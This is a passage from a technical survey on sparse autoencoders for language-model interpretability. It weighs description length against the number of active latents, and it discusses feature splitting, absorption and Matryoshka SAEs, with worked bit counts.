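An SAE with fewer active latents needs a wider dictionary to reach the same error. Lowering L0 therefore reduces the first factor in L0 × (B + log2 D) but increases the second. The description is shortest where these two effects balance, which can happen at a moderate L0.

Suppose that cutting L0 by 1% requires a dictionary s% wider. The cut saves 1% of the code, or 0.01 × L0 × (B + log2 D) bits. The extra width adds about 0.01 × s / ln 2 bits to each index, or 0.01 × L0 × s / ln 2 bits in total. The two are equal when

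s = ln 2 × (B + log2 D)

With 7-bit values and 25,000 latents, the break-even value of s is 0.693 × 21.6, or about 15. Cutting L0 by 1% shortens the code unless it requires a dictionary more than about 15% wider. (The exact figure for a full 1% step is 16%.) For the code length to have a minimum between the extremes, s must be below this threshold for dense codes and above it for sparse ones. The threshold changes slowly with the SAE's size. It is about 10% for 1,000 latents with 5-bit values, and 21% for 16 million latents with 7-bit values.

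Halving the number of active latents leaves the code the same length if the dictionary grows from 25,000 latents to 80 billion. That is 25,000 × 25,000 × 128, or one latent for every ordered pair of the old latents at each of 128 levels of one value relative to the other. One active latent could then replace any two, but encoding it would take as many bits as encoding both. A sparser SAE saves bits only if it can leave out many of these combinations because they never occur or another latent is close enough to them.

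The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results shows how width and L0 trade off in practice. For a TopK SAE with n latents, k of them active, it gives the normalised error L as

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 65 and n = 25,000, the formula gives an error of 0.44. Near that point, widening the dictionary by 1.2% makes up for a 1% cut in k. That increase is far below the 15% threshold, so a sparser and wider SAE would save many bits. In the table, k and n vary while the formula's error stays at 0.44. The last column gives the bits for the decoder, assuming GPT-2's 768 numbers per direction, 8 bits per number and 300 million tokens of text.

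| L0 | Width needed | Code, bits per token | Decoder, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 68,000 | 738 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 294,000 | 403 | 6 |
| 8 | 3.0 million | 228 | 62 |
| 4 | 207 million | 138 | 4,240 |

The code gets shorter with every row of the table. The total has a minimum, near an L0 of 9, only because the decoder's description gets longer. That minimum is not a recommendation, because Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to SAEs with k between 32 and 512, and the last three rows are extrapolations. The decoder column also combines GPT-2's dimensions with a formula for GPT-4. Within the range they tested, the sparsest SAE has the shortest description.

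The position of the minimum also depends on the length of the text. If the text were the 40 billion tokens on which Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, the decoder in the last row would take 32 bits per token instead of 4,240, and an L0 of 4 would beat an L0 of 8. More text makes a sparser SAE look better, even though the network is the same. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the minimum to learn how many features the network uses at once, because its position doesn't depend on the network alone.

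### The bounce in synthetic data

The idea of finding the right dictionary size by counting bits predates the MDL procedure for SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* raised it because researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature and could not tell whether a dictionary was large enough to hold every feature without splitting some of them. It suggested solving both problems by defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations".

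A factorization here means writing a table of activations as the product of a table of sparse codes and a dictionary. Anthropic's team measured the "total information" in the codes and the dictionary. They sorted the entries into a histogram with 100 bins, assigned each entry log2(1/p) bits, where p is the share of entries in its bin, and added up the bits. The simplified count for SAEs leaves out the dictionary.

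For test data, the team generated sparse vectors and randomly projected them into 32 dimensions. The aim was to recover the original vectors. The team varied the dictionary size and the L1 penalty, and plotted error against total information. The solutions "bounced" when the dictionary had as many directions as the data had true factors. These solutions formed the edge of the plot, since no other dictionary size gave a lower error for the same information. Their directions also matched the true ones most closely.

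Counting bits can therefore find the right width when the data are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions. The experiment does not show that a language model's activations have this form, and it tested dictionary size more than L0. Anthropic asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The team added that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence for "real features".

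### Strokes, whole digits and fragments

Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for a minimum in real data by training SAEs directly on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, rather than on a network's activations.

They used BatchTopK SAEs and set ε at a mean squared error of 0.0150, which is a typical error of about 0.12 per pixel if brightness runs from 0 to 1. They usually trained each SAE for more than 1,000 passes through the data, until the error on unseen images settled, but stopped early if the SAE began to memorise. Rounding each nonzero value to about 5 bits changed the error by roughly 0.0001, no more than the differences in error between the SAEs they were comparing.

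Description length was lowest at an intermediate L0, where the latents looked like long pen strokes that several different digits could share. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that looked much like whole digit images from the dataset, and their descriptions were longer because the index of each active latent took more bits. Narrower, denser SAEs had latents that showed small fragments of digits, and at the densest settings these resembled principal components. In this dense range, description length rose in proportion to L0 because most of the bits encoded the values of the active latents.

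Choosing strokes as the best description fits most people's intuition about how digits are made. The evidence would be stronger if Ayonrinde and colleagues had measured interpretability separately instead of judging it by looking at a sample of latents from each SAE. They also noticed that description length began to rise at about the width where latents started to die during training. If that held elsewhere, dead latents would be an easy way to detect an oversized dictionary, but they did not test this systematically.

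In January 2024, Anthropic reported a rather different result from dictionary learning on the activations of small classifiers trained on the same MNIST digits. The classifiers had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The features were templates of whole digits, often several per digit for different ways of drawing it. The team had thought that edges, lines or loops were also possible, but saw none. The templates affected the output as expected, with a "0" template raising the probability that the network gave to "0".

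Latents that represented whole digits were a symptom of too much sparsity in the first study, but in the second they may have been what the network used. A classifier has no obvious need to build digits from strokes if comparing images with templates works. The most compact description of the images is therefore a poor guide to the most compact description of a network's activations, and the MNIST result does not show that the MDL rule finds the features a network uses.

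Anthropic's team also looked for an "elbow", a point where adding features or allowing more of them to be active would suddenly stop reducing the error much, but found none. Reaching a low error took either about as many features as there were images in the dataset or many active features per image. They plotted error, not total information, so the 2023 bounce could still have been there. Still, they were studying a real network, though a tiny one, and saw no sign of a natural dictionary size.

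### The objection about equal error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider MDL difficult to use in practice. They object that it cannot pick an L0 for a given width, because it needs all the candidate SAEs to have nearly the same error, and changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error.

The three Anthropic SAEs mentioned earlier have 131,072 latents each, so an active latent's index takes 17 bits. Its value takes another 7.

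| L0 | Normalised error | Code, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.25 | 216 |
| 33 | 0.16 | 792 |
| 82 | 0.10 | 1,968 |

If ε is 0.25, all three SAEs are accurate enough, and the first has the shortest code. If ε is 0.16, only the second and third are accurate enough, and the second has the shorter code. If ε is 0.10, only the third is accurate enough. At a fixed width, the MDL rule therefore selects the lowest L0 that meets the tolerance. The researcher could find this L0 without counting bits, because it is determined by the choice of ε.

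The same thing happens less obviously when width varies. Rounding an SAE's values more or less coarsely traces a curve of error against bits, known as its rate-distortion curve. An SAE whose curve lies below another's everywhere is the better choice at any tolerance, but if the curves cross, one SAE is better for a rough description and the other for a precise one. The curves of the three SAEs above must cross, since the sparsest has the shortest code at an error of 0.25 but cannot reach 0.16 however finely its values are rounded. One of the MDL paper's authors expected crossings when every latent gets the same number of bits, but had not tested for them rigorously. The MNIST study used a single tolerance, so it does not show whether strokes would still have been the best choice at a looser or tighter one.

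Comparing SAEs at equal error also disadvantages those whose latents each match one concept. Mencattini and colleagues proved this for a simplified model in which concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are either present or absent. For an SAE with unmixed latents, the error plus L0 always equals the average number of concepts present. If two concepts are present on average and L0 is 1.5, the error is 0.5. A latent that combines two concepts can remove two units of error when both are present, so mixing can reach the same error with a lower L0. Whenever the best SAE at some L0 is mixed, an unmixed SAE needs a higher L0 to be at least as accurate. At equal width, the simple formula gives the unmixed SAE a longer code, so the MDL procedure would reject it.

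Each width also needs several training runs before one comes close enough to ε, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that such a search may require a lot of compute. They suggest adding the entropy to the training loss so that a single run could minimise description length directly, but leave this to future work.

### Counting the bits for the residual

The objection applies to the five-step procedure, but MDL in general does not require equal errors. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite Ramirez and Sapiro's 2012 work, which applied MDL to sparse coding and dictionary learning. If the sender also transmits the residual, as in Fel and colleagues' count, the totals can be compared even when the SAEs have different errors.

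*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) similarly interprets the terms of an ordinary training loss as description lengths, with the squared error for the residual, an L1 penalty for the codes, and a penalty on every dictionary direction in use for the dictionary. But the researcher still sets the L1 weight by hand. Only an actual count of bits determines how much added error a reduction in L0 is worth, which the sparsity-reconstruction plot doesn't show.

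For a residual with a Gaussian distribution, the exchange rate follows from the formula in the previous section. If each of the d numbers in the residual has the same variance, describing them down to an error δ takes

(d/2) × log2(error / δ)

bits. One more active latent adds B + log2 D bits to the code. It is worth adding if it shortens the description of the residual by more than that. With d = 768 and 21.6 bits per latent, the error must fall by a factor of 2^(−2 × 21.6 / 768), or 0.962. An extra latent therefore has to remove about 3.8% of the remaining error.

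The GPT-2 SAE from the previous section is close to this threshold. Its 65 latents reduce the error from 100% to 7% of the variance. If each removed the same share of the remaining error, that share would be 4.0%, which is only just enough. The strongest latents remove more than the weakest, so at 21.6 bits per latent the weakest probably fall short, and a lower L0 would give a shorter total. However, 21.6 bits is too many for the last few latents because it includes bits for the order of the list. Without those bits, adding a 66th latent to a set of 65 takes 15.6 bits, and the latent only has to remove 2.8% of the remaining error. Whether GPT-2's 65th latent does so would have to be measured.

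Residual coding can be used to pick an L0 at a fixed width from Anthropic's three SAEs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say MDL cannot do. Going from an L0 of 9 to 33 adds 576 bits to the code and saves 0.32 bits on each number in the residual, so it shortens the total only if the activation has more than about 1,800 numbers. Going from 33 to 82 adds 1,176 bits and saves 0.34 bits per number, so it shortens the total only above about 3,500 numbers. The best L0 of the three is therefore 9 for activations below the first threshold, 33 for those between the two, and 82 for those above the second.

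Under the formula, an extra latent has to remove a smaller share of the remaining error when the activation is longer. The share is only 0.7% for an activation with 4,096 numbers, about a fifth of what it is for one with 768. Larger models have longer activations, so the MDL rule would give them a higher L0 if latents were otherwise equally useful.

Residual coding also makes the tolerance δ matter less. As long as every SAE's error is larger than δ, changing δ changes every total by the same number of bits, so it does not affect which SAE has the shortest description. The tolerance matters again once an SAE's error falls below δ, because its residual then takes no bits and further accuracy cannot shorten the description. A researcher who sets δ at 20%, as Fel and colleagues did for two of their three tasks, has in effect decided not to spend extra bits on explaining much more than 80% of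 the variance.

The calculation depends on the residual being Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Squared error also counts every part of an activation equally, including any part the network never uses. Residual coding could therefore justify a higher L0 to capture detail that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

### Bits per token in language models

No published study appears to have carried out the five steps on a language model, or to have measured how an SAE's bits per token change with L0 at equal error. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this. Fel and colleagues count every kind of bit, but for an image model. Mencattini and colleagues include SAEs for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models, but use L0 as the rate.

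*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) comes closer to a count of bits for language-model SAEs. To compare SAEs with another way of summarising a model's internal states, it measures how many bits are needed to identify the SAE latents in each 50-token stretch of text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The count is the number of latents reported per stretch times the entropy of their distribution. It leaves out the latents' values and the reconstruction error, so it cannot help to choose L0.

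Rate-distortion curves in bits per token exist for GPT-2 Small, though not for SAEs. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) studies models split between two machines, which have to send activations to each other. It compresses these activations with a learned method and measures distortion by how well the model predicts text. When the split came early in the model, 150 bits per token were enough to match the predictions of the uncompressed version, which sends 12,288. Later splits needed more bits for the same quality.

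At 150 bits, this code is about a ninth as long as the published figure for the GPT-2 SAE. The comparison is loose because the split came at a different layer and the study's training loss penalizes the number of bits, which may have made the activations easier to compress. The compressed code also doesn't need parts that a person can read separately. Still, the result suggests that most of the detail in an activation matters little for predicting the next token. If so, basing the tolerance on prediction loss instead of squared error could allow a much shorter code, and the MDL rule might choose a different L0.

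Published figures for existing SAEs allow a small check on real activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) lists the L0 and squared error of two pairs of SAEs, with one SAE in each pair twice as wide as the other. The last column below shows the result of the simple formula with 7-bit values.

| Model | Width | L0 | Squared error | Code, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
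| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 | 911 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 41.5 | 1.59 | 913 |

The two GPT-2 SAEs had the same sparsity penalty but differ in width, L0 and error. Comparing them with the five-step procedure would require further training runs. With residual coding, the wider SAE needs 111 more bits for its code and about 113 fewer for its residual, so the two are practically tied.

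For Gemma 2 2B, the wider SAE has an error 8% lower. The model's activations have 2,304 numbers, so the lower error saves about 131 bits on the residual, while the code grows by only 2 bits. The wider dictionary is clearly better by this measure, which agrees with the direction of Gao and colleagues' formula. But two SAEs per model are too few to locate the minimum, and both Gemma SAEs have an L0 close to 42. Finding the best L0 would require the same calculation for SAEs at the same layer with L0 values from about 10 to several hundred.

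## Where fewer bits and fewer active latents disagree

A wider SAE can lower L0 by giving a narrow concept its own latent, so that one latent is active instead of two. Several narrow latents often replace a general one, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a "math" latent that splits into latents for algebra and geometry. They also found separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L" in an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

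Some splits are useful, such as the two "L" latents, which are easy to identify and separate cases that a researcher may want to tell apart. Ayonrinde and colleagues object to splits that use up latents without explaining anything more, such as the dozens of latents that Bricken and colleagues found for the letter "P" in different contexts. L0 can't separate good splits from bad ones, because it improves with any split that leaves fewer latents active. Description length also depends on how often each latent is active, so it sometimes gives a different answer.

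### Two features that may occur together

Suppose a network has two features, "red" and "triangle", each either present or absent. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two SAEs that both reconstruct the activations perfectly. The first has one latent per feature, and both are active for a red triangle. The second has three latents, for "red but not a triangle", "triangle but not red" and "red triangle", and at most one is active at a time. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "feature composition" for the merging of independent concepts into a single latent like "red triangle".

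If A occurs on a fraction p_A of tokens, B on p_B, and both on p_AB, then L0 is p_A + p_B for the first SAE and p_A + p_B − p_AB for the second. So the second is sparser if the two features ever occur together.

To count bits, we need the entropy of a latent that is active with probability p:

H(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p))

Suppose each feature is present on 10% of tokens, independently of the other, so both are present on 1%. The two-latent code takes 2 × H(0.10) = 0.938 bits per token. The three-latent code takes 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. Splitting lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but makes the description slightly longer.

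If the features instead occur together on 8% of tokens, with each still present on 10%, the two-latent code still takes 0.938 bits, because each latent is active as often as before. The three-latent code falls to 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits and its L0 falls to 0.12, so it now has both fewer bits and fewer active latents than the two-latent code.

### Paying twice for dependence

The two codes always carry the same information, since anyone who has one can work out the other. Their joint entropy, the number of bits needed to describe all the latents together in the best possible way, is therefore the same. Any difference in description length comes from adding up the latents' entropies separately:

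H(z₁) + H(z₂) + … = H(z₁, z₂, …) + C

The extra term C, known as the total correlation, is the number of bits wasted by encoding each latent as if it were independent of the others. It is zero only if the latents are independent.

| A and B together on | Code | L0 | Bits, latents separately | Bits, latents jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
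| 1% of tokens (independent) | Three latents | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% of tokens | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
| 8% of tokens | Three latents | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

In the third row, the two-latent code wastes 0.258 bits. Once A is known to be active, B is 80% likely to be active too, so encoding that B is active should take only 0.3 bits. The additive code encodes B independently of A, so it uses 3.3 bits, as it would for any event with a probability of 10%.

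The three latents are not independent either, because when one is active, the other two can't be. But each is usually inactive anyway, so the receiver learns very little from this. The waste is 0.016 bits when A and B are independent and less than 0.01 bits when they usually occur together.

If two features each occur on 10% of tokens, splitting starts to save bits when they occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, which is 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. Ayonrinde and colleagues draw the same kind of boundary for other rates and hope it could reduce undesirable splitting in practice, but they did not test it on trained SAEs.

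Independent additivity requires adding up the entropy of each latent separately. So among codes that carry the same information, the MDL rule selects the one whose latents are closest to being statistically independent. Independent component analysis, a much older method, also looks for directions that are as independent as possible.

Latents that activate independently may not match the features a network uses. In text about road signs, "red" and "triangle" might occur together most of the time, but the network could use them for different purposes. The MDL rule would merge them because it depends only on how often they coincide.

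The shorter formula from earlier, L0 × (B + log2 D), does not give this boundary. For an SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit values, adding one latent lengthens the indices by a total of about 0.004 bits per token. Each red triangle then takes 21.6 fewer bits, because it needs one active latent instead of two. Splitting therefore reduces the total number of bits if red triangles occur on more than about one token in 6,000. A researcher using the shorter formula will nearly always make the same decision about a split as one using L0.

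### General and specific concepts

L0 and description length disagree most clearly when one concept implies another. Every bird is an animal, so an "animal" feature is present whenever a "bird" feature is. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a conventional SAE would represent the pair with one latent for birds and another for "generic animals", meaning animals other than birds, so that only one is active at a time.

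They compare this with a conditional code, in which the sender first states whether "animal" is active, and mentions "bird" only if it is. The description length is

H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B|A)

where p_A is the share of tokens that involve an animal and p_B|A is the share of those that involve a bird.

If 25% of tokens in a text about wildlife involve an animal and 5% involve a bird, p_B|A is 0.2 and the conditional code takes 0.811 + 0.25 × 0.722 = 0.992 bits. The table also includes an SAE that has ordinary "animal" and "bird" latents but encodes them separately.

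| Code | Latents active for a bird | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", encoded separately | both | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| "Generic animal" and "bird", encoded separately | "bird" only | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is active | both | 0.30 | 0.992 |

The paper gives the conditional code's L0 as p_A + p_B|A, which would be 0.45 here. It should be p_A + p_B, or 0.30, because the "bird" latent is active on 5% of all tokens, not 20%.

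A researcher minimising L0 would always choose the "generic animal" latent. The conditional code always has the shortest description because its length equals the joint entropy.

This advantage requires a conditional code. The five-step MDL procedure adds up separate entropies, which gives 1.008 bits for the "generic animal" SAE and 1.098 for the one with an ordinary "animal" latent. The "generic animal" SAE needs fewer bits whenever animals appear on no more than half of the tokens, because narrowing "animal" to "generic animal" then makes a rare event rarer, which lowers its entropy. For an ordinary SAE, then, choosing the fewest bits selects the same narrowed latent as choosing the fewest active latents.

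Even the conditional code saves only 0.017 bits, or 1.6%, compared with the "generic animal" SAE. The saving almost disappears for rare concepts. It would be 0.03% if 1% of tokens involved an animal and 0.2% involved a bird.

These examples also leave out the latents' values. If each active latent had a 7-bit value, the conditional code would send two values for every bird, and the second would add 0.35 bits per token, far more than the 0.017 saved. The second value is useful if the network varies the strength of "animal" and "bird" separately, because a single "bird" latent can't reproduce that. The "generic animal" SAE then has a larger error, so comparing code lengths alone is no longer fair.

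### How absorption hides a general feature

Someone who looks at the tokens that most activate a "generic animal" latent will see dogs, horses and fish, label it "animal", and not notice that it never activates on birds. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. A latent seems to represent a general concept but is inactive on some examples of it, because a more specific latent has absorbed the general concept's direction.

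Their main example comes from an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. One latent is active on most tokens that start with "S", but not on "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

They trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the first letter from the activation, to measure how much of the "starts with S" direction each latent contained. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

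Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for "S". The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from that latent before setting it to zero. The model was therefore using the part of the "short" latent that carried the first letter.

The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. In this case, a specific feature f₂ occurs only when a general feature f₁ does. Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The degree of absorption is δ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

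| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Specific latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

When only f₁ is present, the general latent has the value 1 and the specific latent is inactive. When both features are present, the general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is exact for every δ. The sum of the two values, which the L1 penalty tries to reduce, is 2 − δ. Training can therefore lower the penalty by raising δ, without any cost in error.

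In the proof, the specific latent's direction can grow longer as δ increases. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the length at 1 or counting it in the penalty. Absorption still lowers the penalty under those rules, but by less. On a token with both features, full absorption reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on synthetic data with four perpendicular features, one present 25% of the time and three present 5% of the time. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent became inactive whenever both were present. The rates match those in the wildlife example, so L0 for this pair of latents fell from 0.30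 to 0.25.

Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature, and a single absorbing latent cannot reproduce that variation. When both features were at full strength, the general latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1, making a small correction to the absorbing latent's output. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent became inactive. Some absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy.

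TopK-style SAEs have no sparsity penalty for absorption to reduce, but absorption still frees an active latent for another use. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 and 12 features, two of which formed a general and specific pair. By the rates they give, an average of 2.14 features were present at once, slightly more than the SAE could represent separately. Full absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit of 2. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the SAE would still have absorbed the feature with k = 3, when it would have had latents to spare.

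A strong sparsity penalty can also remove the specific latents and keep the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this outcome, in which concepts such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. They calculate when one shared latent has a lower loss than a separate latent for each of the k specific concepts present. If λ is the penalty per active latent and each concept differs from the shared direction by a component of length α, the shared latent wins when

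λ > α² × k / (k − 1)

One way to derive this formula is to compare the total loss for separate latents and a shared latent. When k related concepts are present, separate latents incur a penalty of kλ and no error, while a shared latent incurs a penalty of λ and an error of kα². The threshold for λ is 2α² with two concepts present and 1.11α² with ten, so a weaker penalty is enough to remove the detail when many related concepts are present together. The formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues tested.

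### Measuring absorption in language models

To find out how common absorption is in practice, Chanin and colleagues used first letters, because the correct answer is known for every token. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe for each letter on the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for that letter. Start with the best one, and add another if it raises the F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splits such as uppercase and lowercase.
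3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
4. Estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each latent were zero. Count a case of absorption if one latent has an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other, and its direction has a cosine of more than 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

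Chanin and colleagues applied this to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with a lower L0 and in wider ones, and it varied widely between letters. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained with an L1 penalty or TopK on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. All of the hundreds of SAEs they tested showed absorption. They concluded that adjusting the width or sparsity of an SAE can reduce absorption but not remove it.

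The low rate of false alarms in very sparse SAEs can make their misses harder to notice. At low L0, first-letter latents were rarely active on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones, and at high L0 the reverse was true. Researchers who check a latent only by looking at its most active examples would see the false alarms but not the misses.

The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is weakly active. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later token, and changing the original token no longer affects the answer.

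*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, replaces the rate with a score that avoids these limits. The score is calculated from how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies, without changing the model's activations. If the main latents supply 0.2 and other latents 0.6, the score for that token is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A token scores zero if the main latents supply the whole amount.

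The new score detects partial absorption, but its default settings don't limit how many other latents can count as absorbing. A latent only has to add to the probe's direction, however small the cosine between its direction and the probe's. The score may therefore include small overlaps between unrelated latents, as well as cases like "short".

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values between 20 and 1,000. Absorption again decreased as L0 rose. It increased with width in every type of SAE, though only slightly in one type described in the next part. For most SAEs, these results conflict with the simple bit count, which favours wider and sparser dictionaries under Gao and colleagues' formula.

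Both measures test only the spelling of single tokens. They show that absorption affects SAEs for real language models, but the rates for concepts such as "animal" and "bird" could be quite different.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues proposed changing the training so that a general latent has to stay active. They named their design after Russian nesting dolls, because each SAE contains several smaller ones. Their largest experiments used a dictionary of 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 also formed a dictionary of their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720.

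Training requires each of these dictionaries to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. If x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂_2048‖² + ‖x − x̂_6144‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_65536‖²

plus a small term that keeps latents from dying.

Suppose the smallest dictionary, made up of the first 2,048 latents, includes "animal" but not "bird", and the two features have length 1 and perpendicular directions. If the "animal" latent is active on a bird, the smallest dictionary leaves out only the "bird" part, and the squared error is 1. If the "animal" latent is inactive because "bird" has absorbed it, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and the error is 2. Absorption adds the same error in every dictionary that contains "animal" but not "bird". An ordinary SAE has only the full dictionary, which reconstructs the bird equally well with or without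 absorption.

The nested loss has no effect if both latents enter at the same size, because every dictionary then contains both or neither. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new sizes at random for each training step. This avoids fixed groups, but fixed sizes gave slightly better results on Gemma 2 2B.

The first test of the Matryoshka SAE used synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where each specific feature occurs only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, the parents' latents became inactive when their children were active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with only small errors. However, the comparison may overstate its advantage, because the training details list automatic adjustment of L0 towards the true average of 1.23 as specific to the Matryoshka SAE.

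The next test used a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue" as well as a general one that still responded to both.

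Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with six other types, including BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same data. The table gives their results at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

They took the test from SAEBench, but their description of it is close to the original rate. Under the original measure, 0.49 would mean that absorption occurred on about half of the tokens. Under the score SAEBench later published, it would mean that other latents supplied about half of each letter's direction on average. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage is large under either measure.

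It came with a slightly larger error and about 50% more training time. The Matryoshka SAEs also did better on several tests of whether latents isolate labelled concepts. Karvonen and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Matryoshka paper, likewise found them best on absorption, but often no better than other types at an L0 above 200.

Nesting has not completely solved the problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits the design with large reductions in absorption and splitting, but proposes a further training method to make the latents less redundant and more stable. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. They train pairs of general and specific latents using two conditions, one on when the specific latent may be active and one on how the pair reconstructs the activation. They report that Tree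 SAE finds such pairs much better than existing SAEs.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a design even closer to the conditional code. A small SAE detects general concepts, and each general concept has its own group of specific latents. Only a few groups are used for any input. Suppose 65,536 latents form 4,096 families, each with one general latent and 15 specific ones. Identifying the family takes 12 bits, and choosing one of its specific latents, or none, takes another 4. "Animal" and "bird" together then take 16 bits, the same as "bird" alone in an ordinary dictionary of that size, where listing both would take 32.

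### The missing count for Matryoshka SAEs

No one appears to have published the description length of a Matryoshka SAE, although measuring it would directly test whether counting bits favours less absorption. Karvonen and colleagues report in their contribution statement that three of them explored an MDL evaluation, but it is not among the eight tests in SAEBench.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of description length for the two SAEs in the table above. Both have about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, so the simple formula with 7-bit values gives each a code of 40 × (7 + 16) = 920 bits. The Matryoshka SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 28% for the BatchTopK SAE. By the Gaussian formula, its residual therefore takes about 115 more bits for an activation with 2,304 numbers. Because the percentages are rounded, the true difference could be from about 60 to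 170 bits. The BatchTopK SAE would be the choice under the MDL rule, despite its far higher absorption.

A conditional code might reverse this result. In a Matryoshka SAE, a general latent should often be active together with its specific ones, but the simple formula counts the full number of bits for each. To find out how many bits a conditional code would save, researchers would have to measure how often each specific latent is active with and without its general one, and how closely their values are related. They would need similar measurements for the BatchTopK SAE, whose latents may depend on one another in other ways.

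## What goes wrong when too few or too many latents are active

Absorption involves a specific feature that occurs only with a general one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a low L0 also damages latents when two features merely tend to occur together or apart. It causes feature mixing, in which one latent's direction contains parts of several features. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so they first studied mixing on synthetic data, where they could choose the features and compare each latent with the feature it should match. The true L0 is the average number of features present per input.

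### Synthetic data with five and fifty features

The smaller experiment used five perpendicular features, with an average of two present at a time. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four in one version, and −0.4 in another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso initialized a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution, with one latent per feature, and then trained it with an L0 of 1.8.

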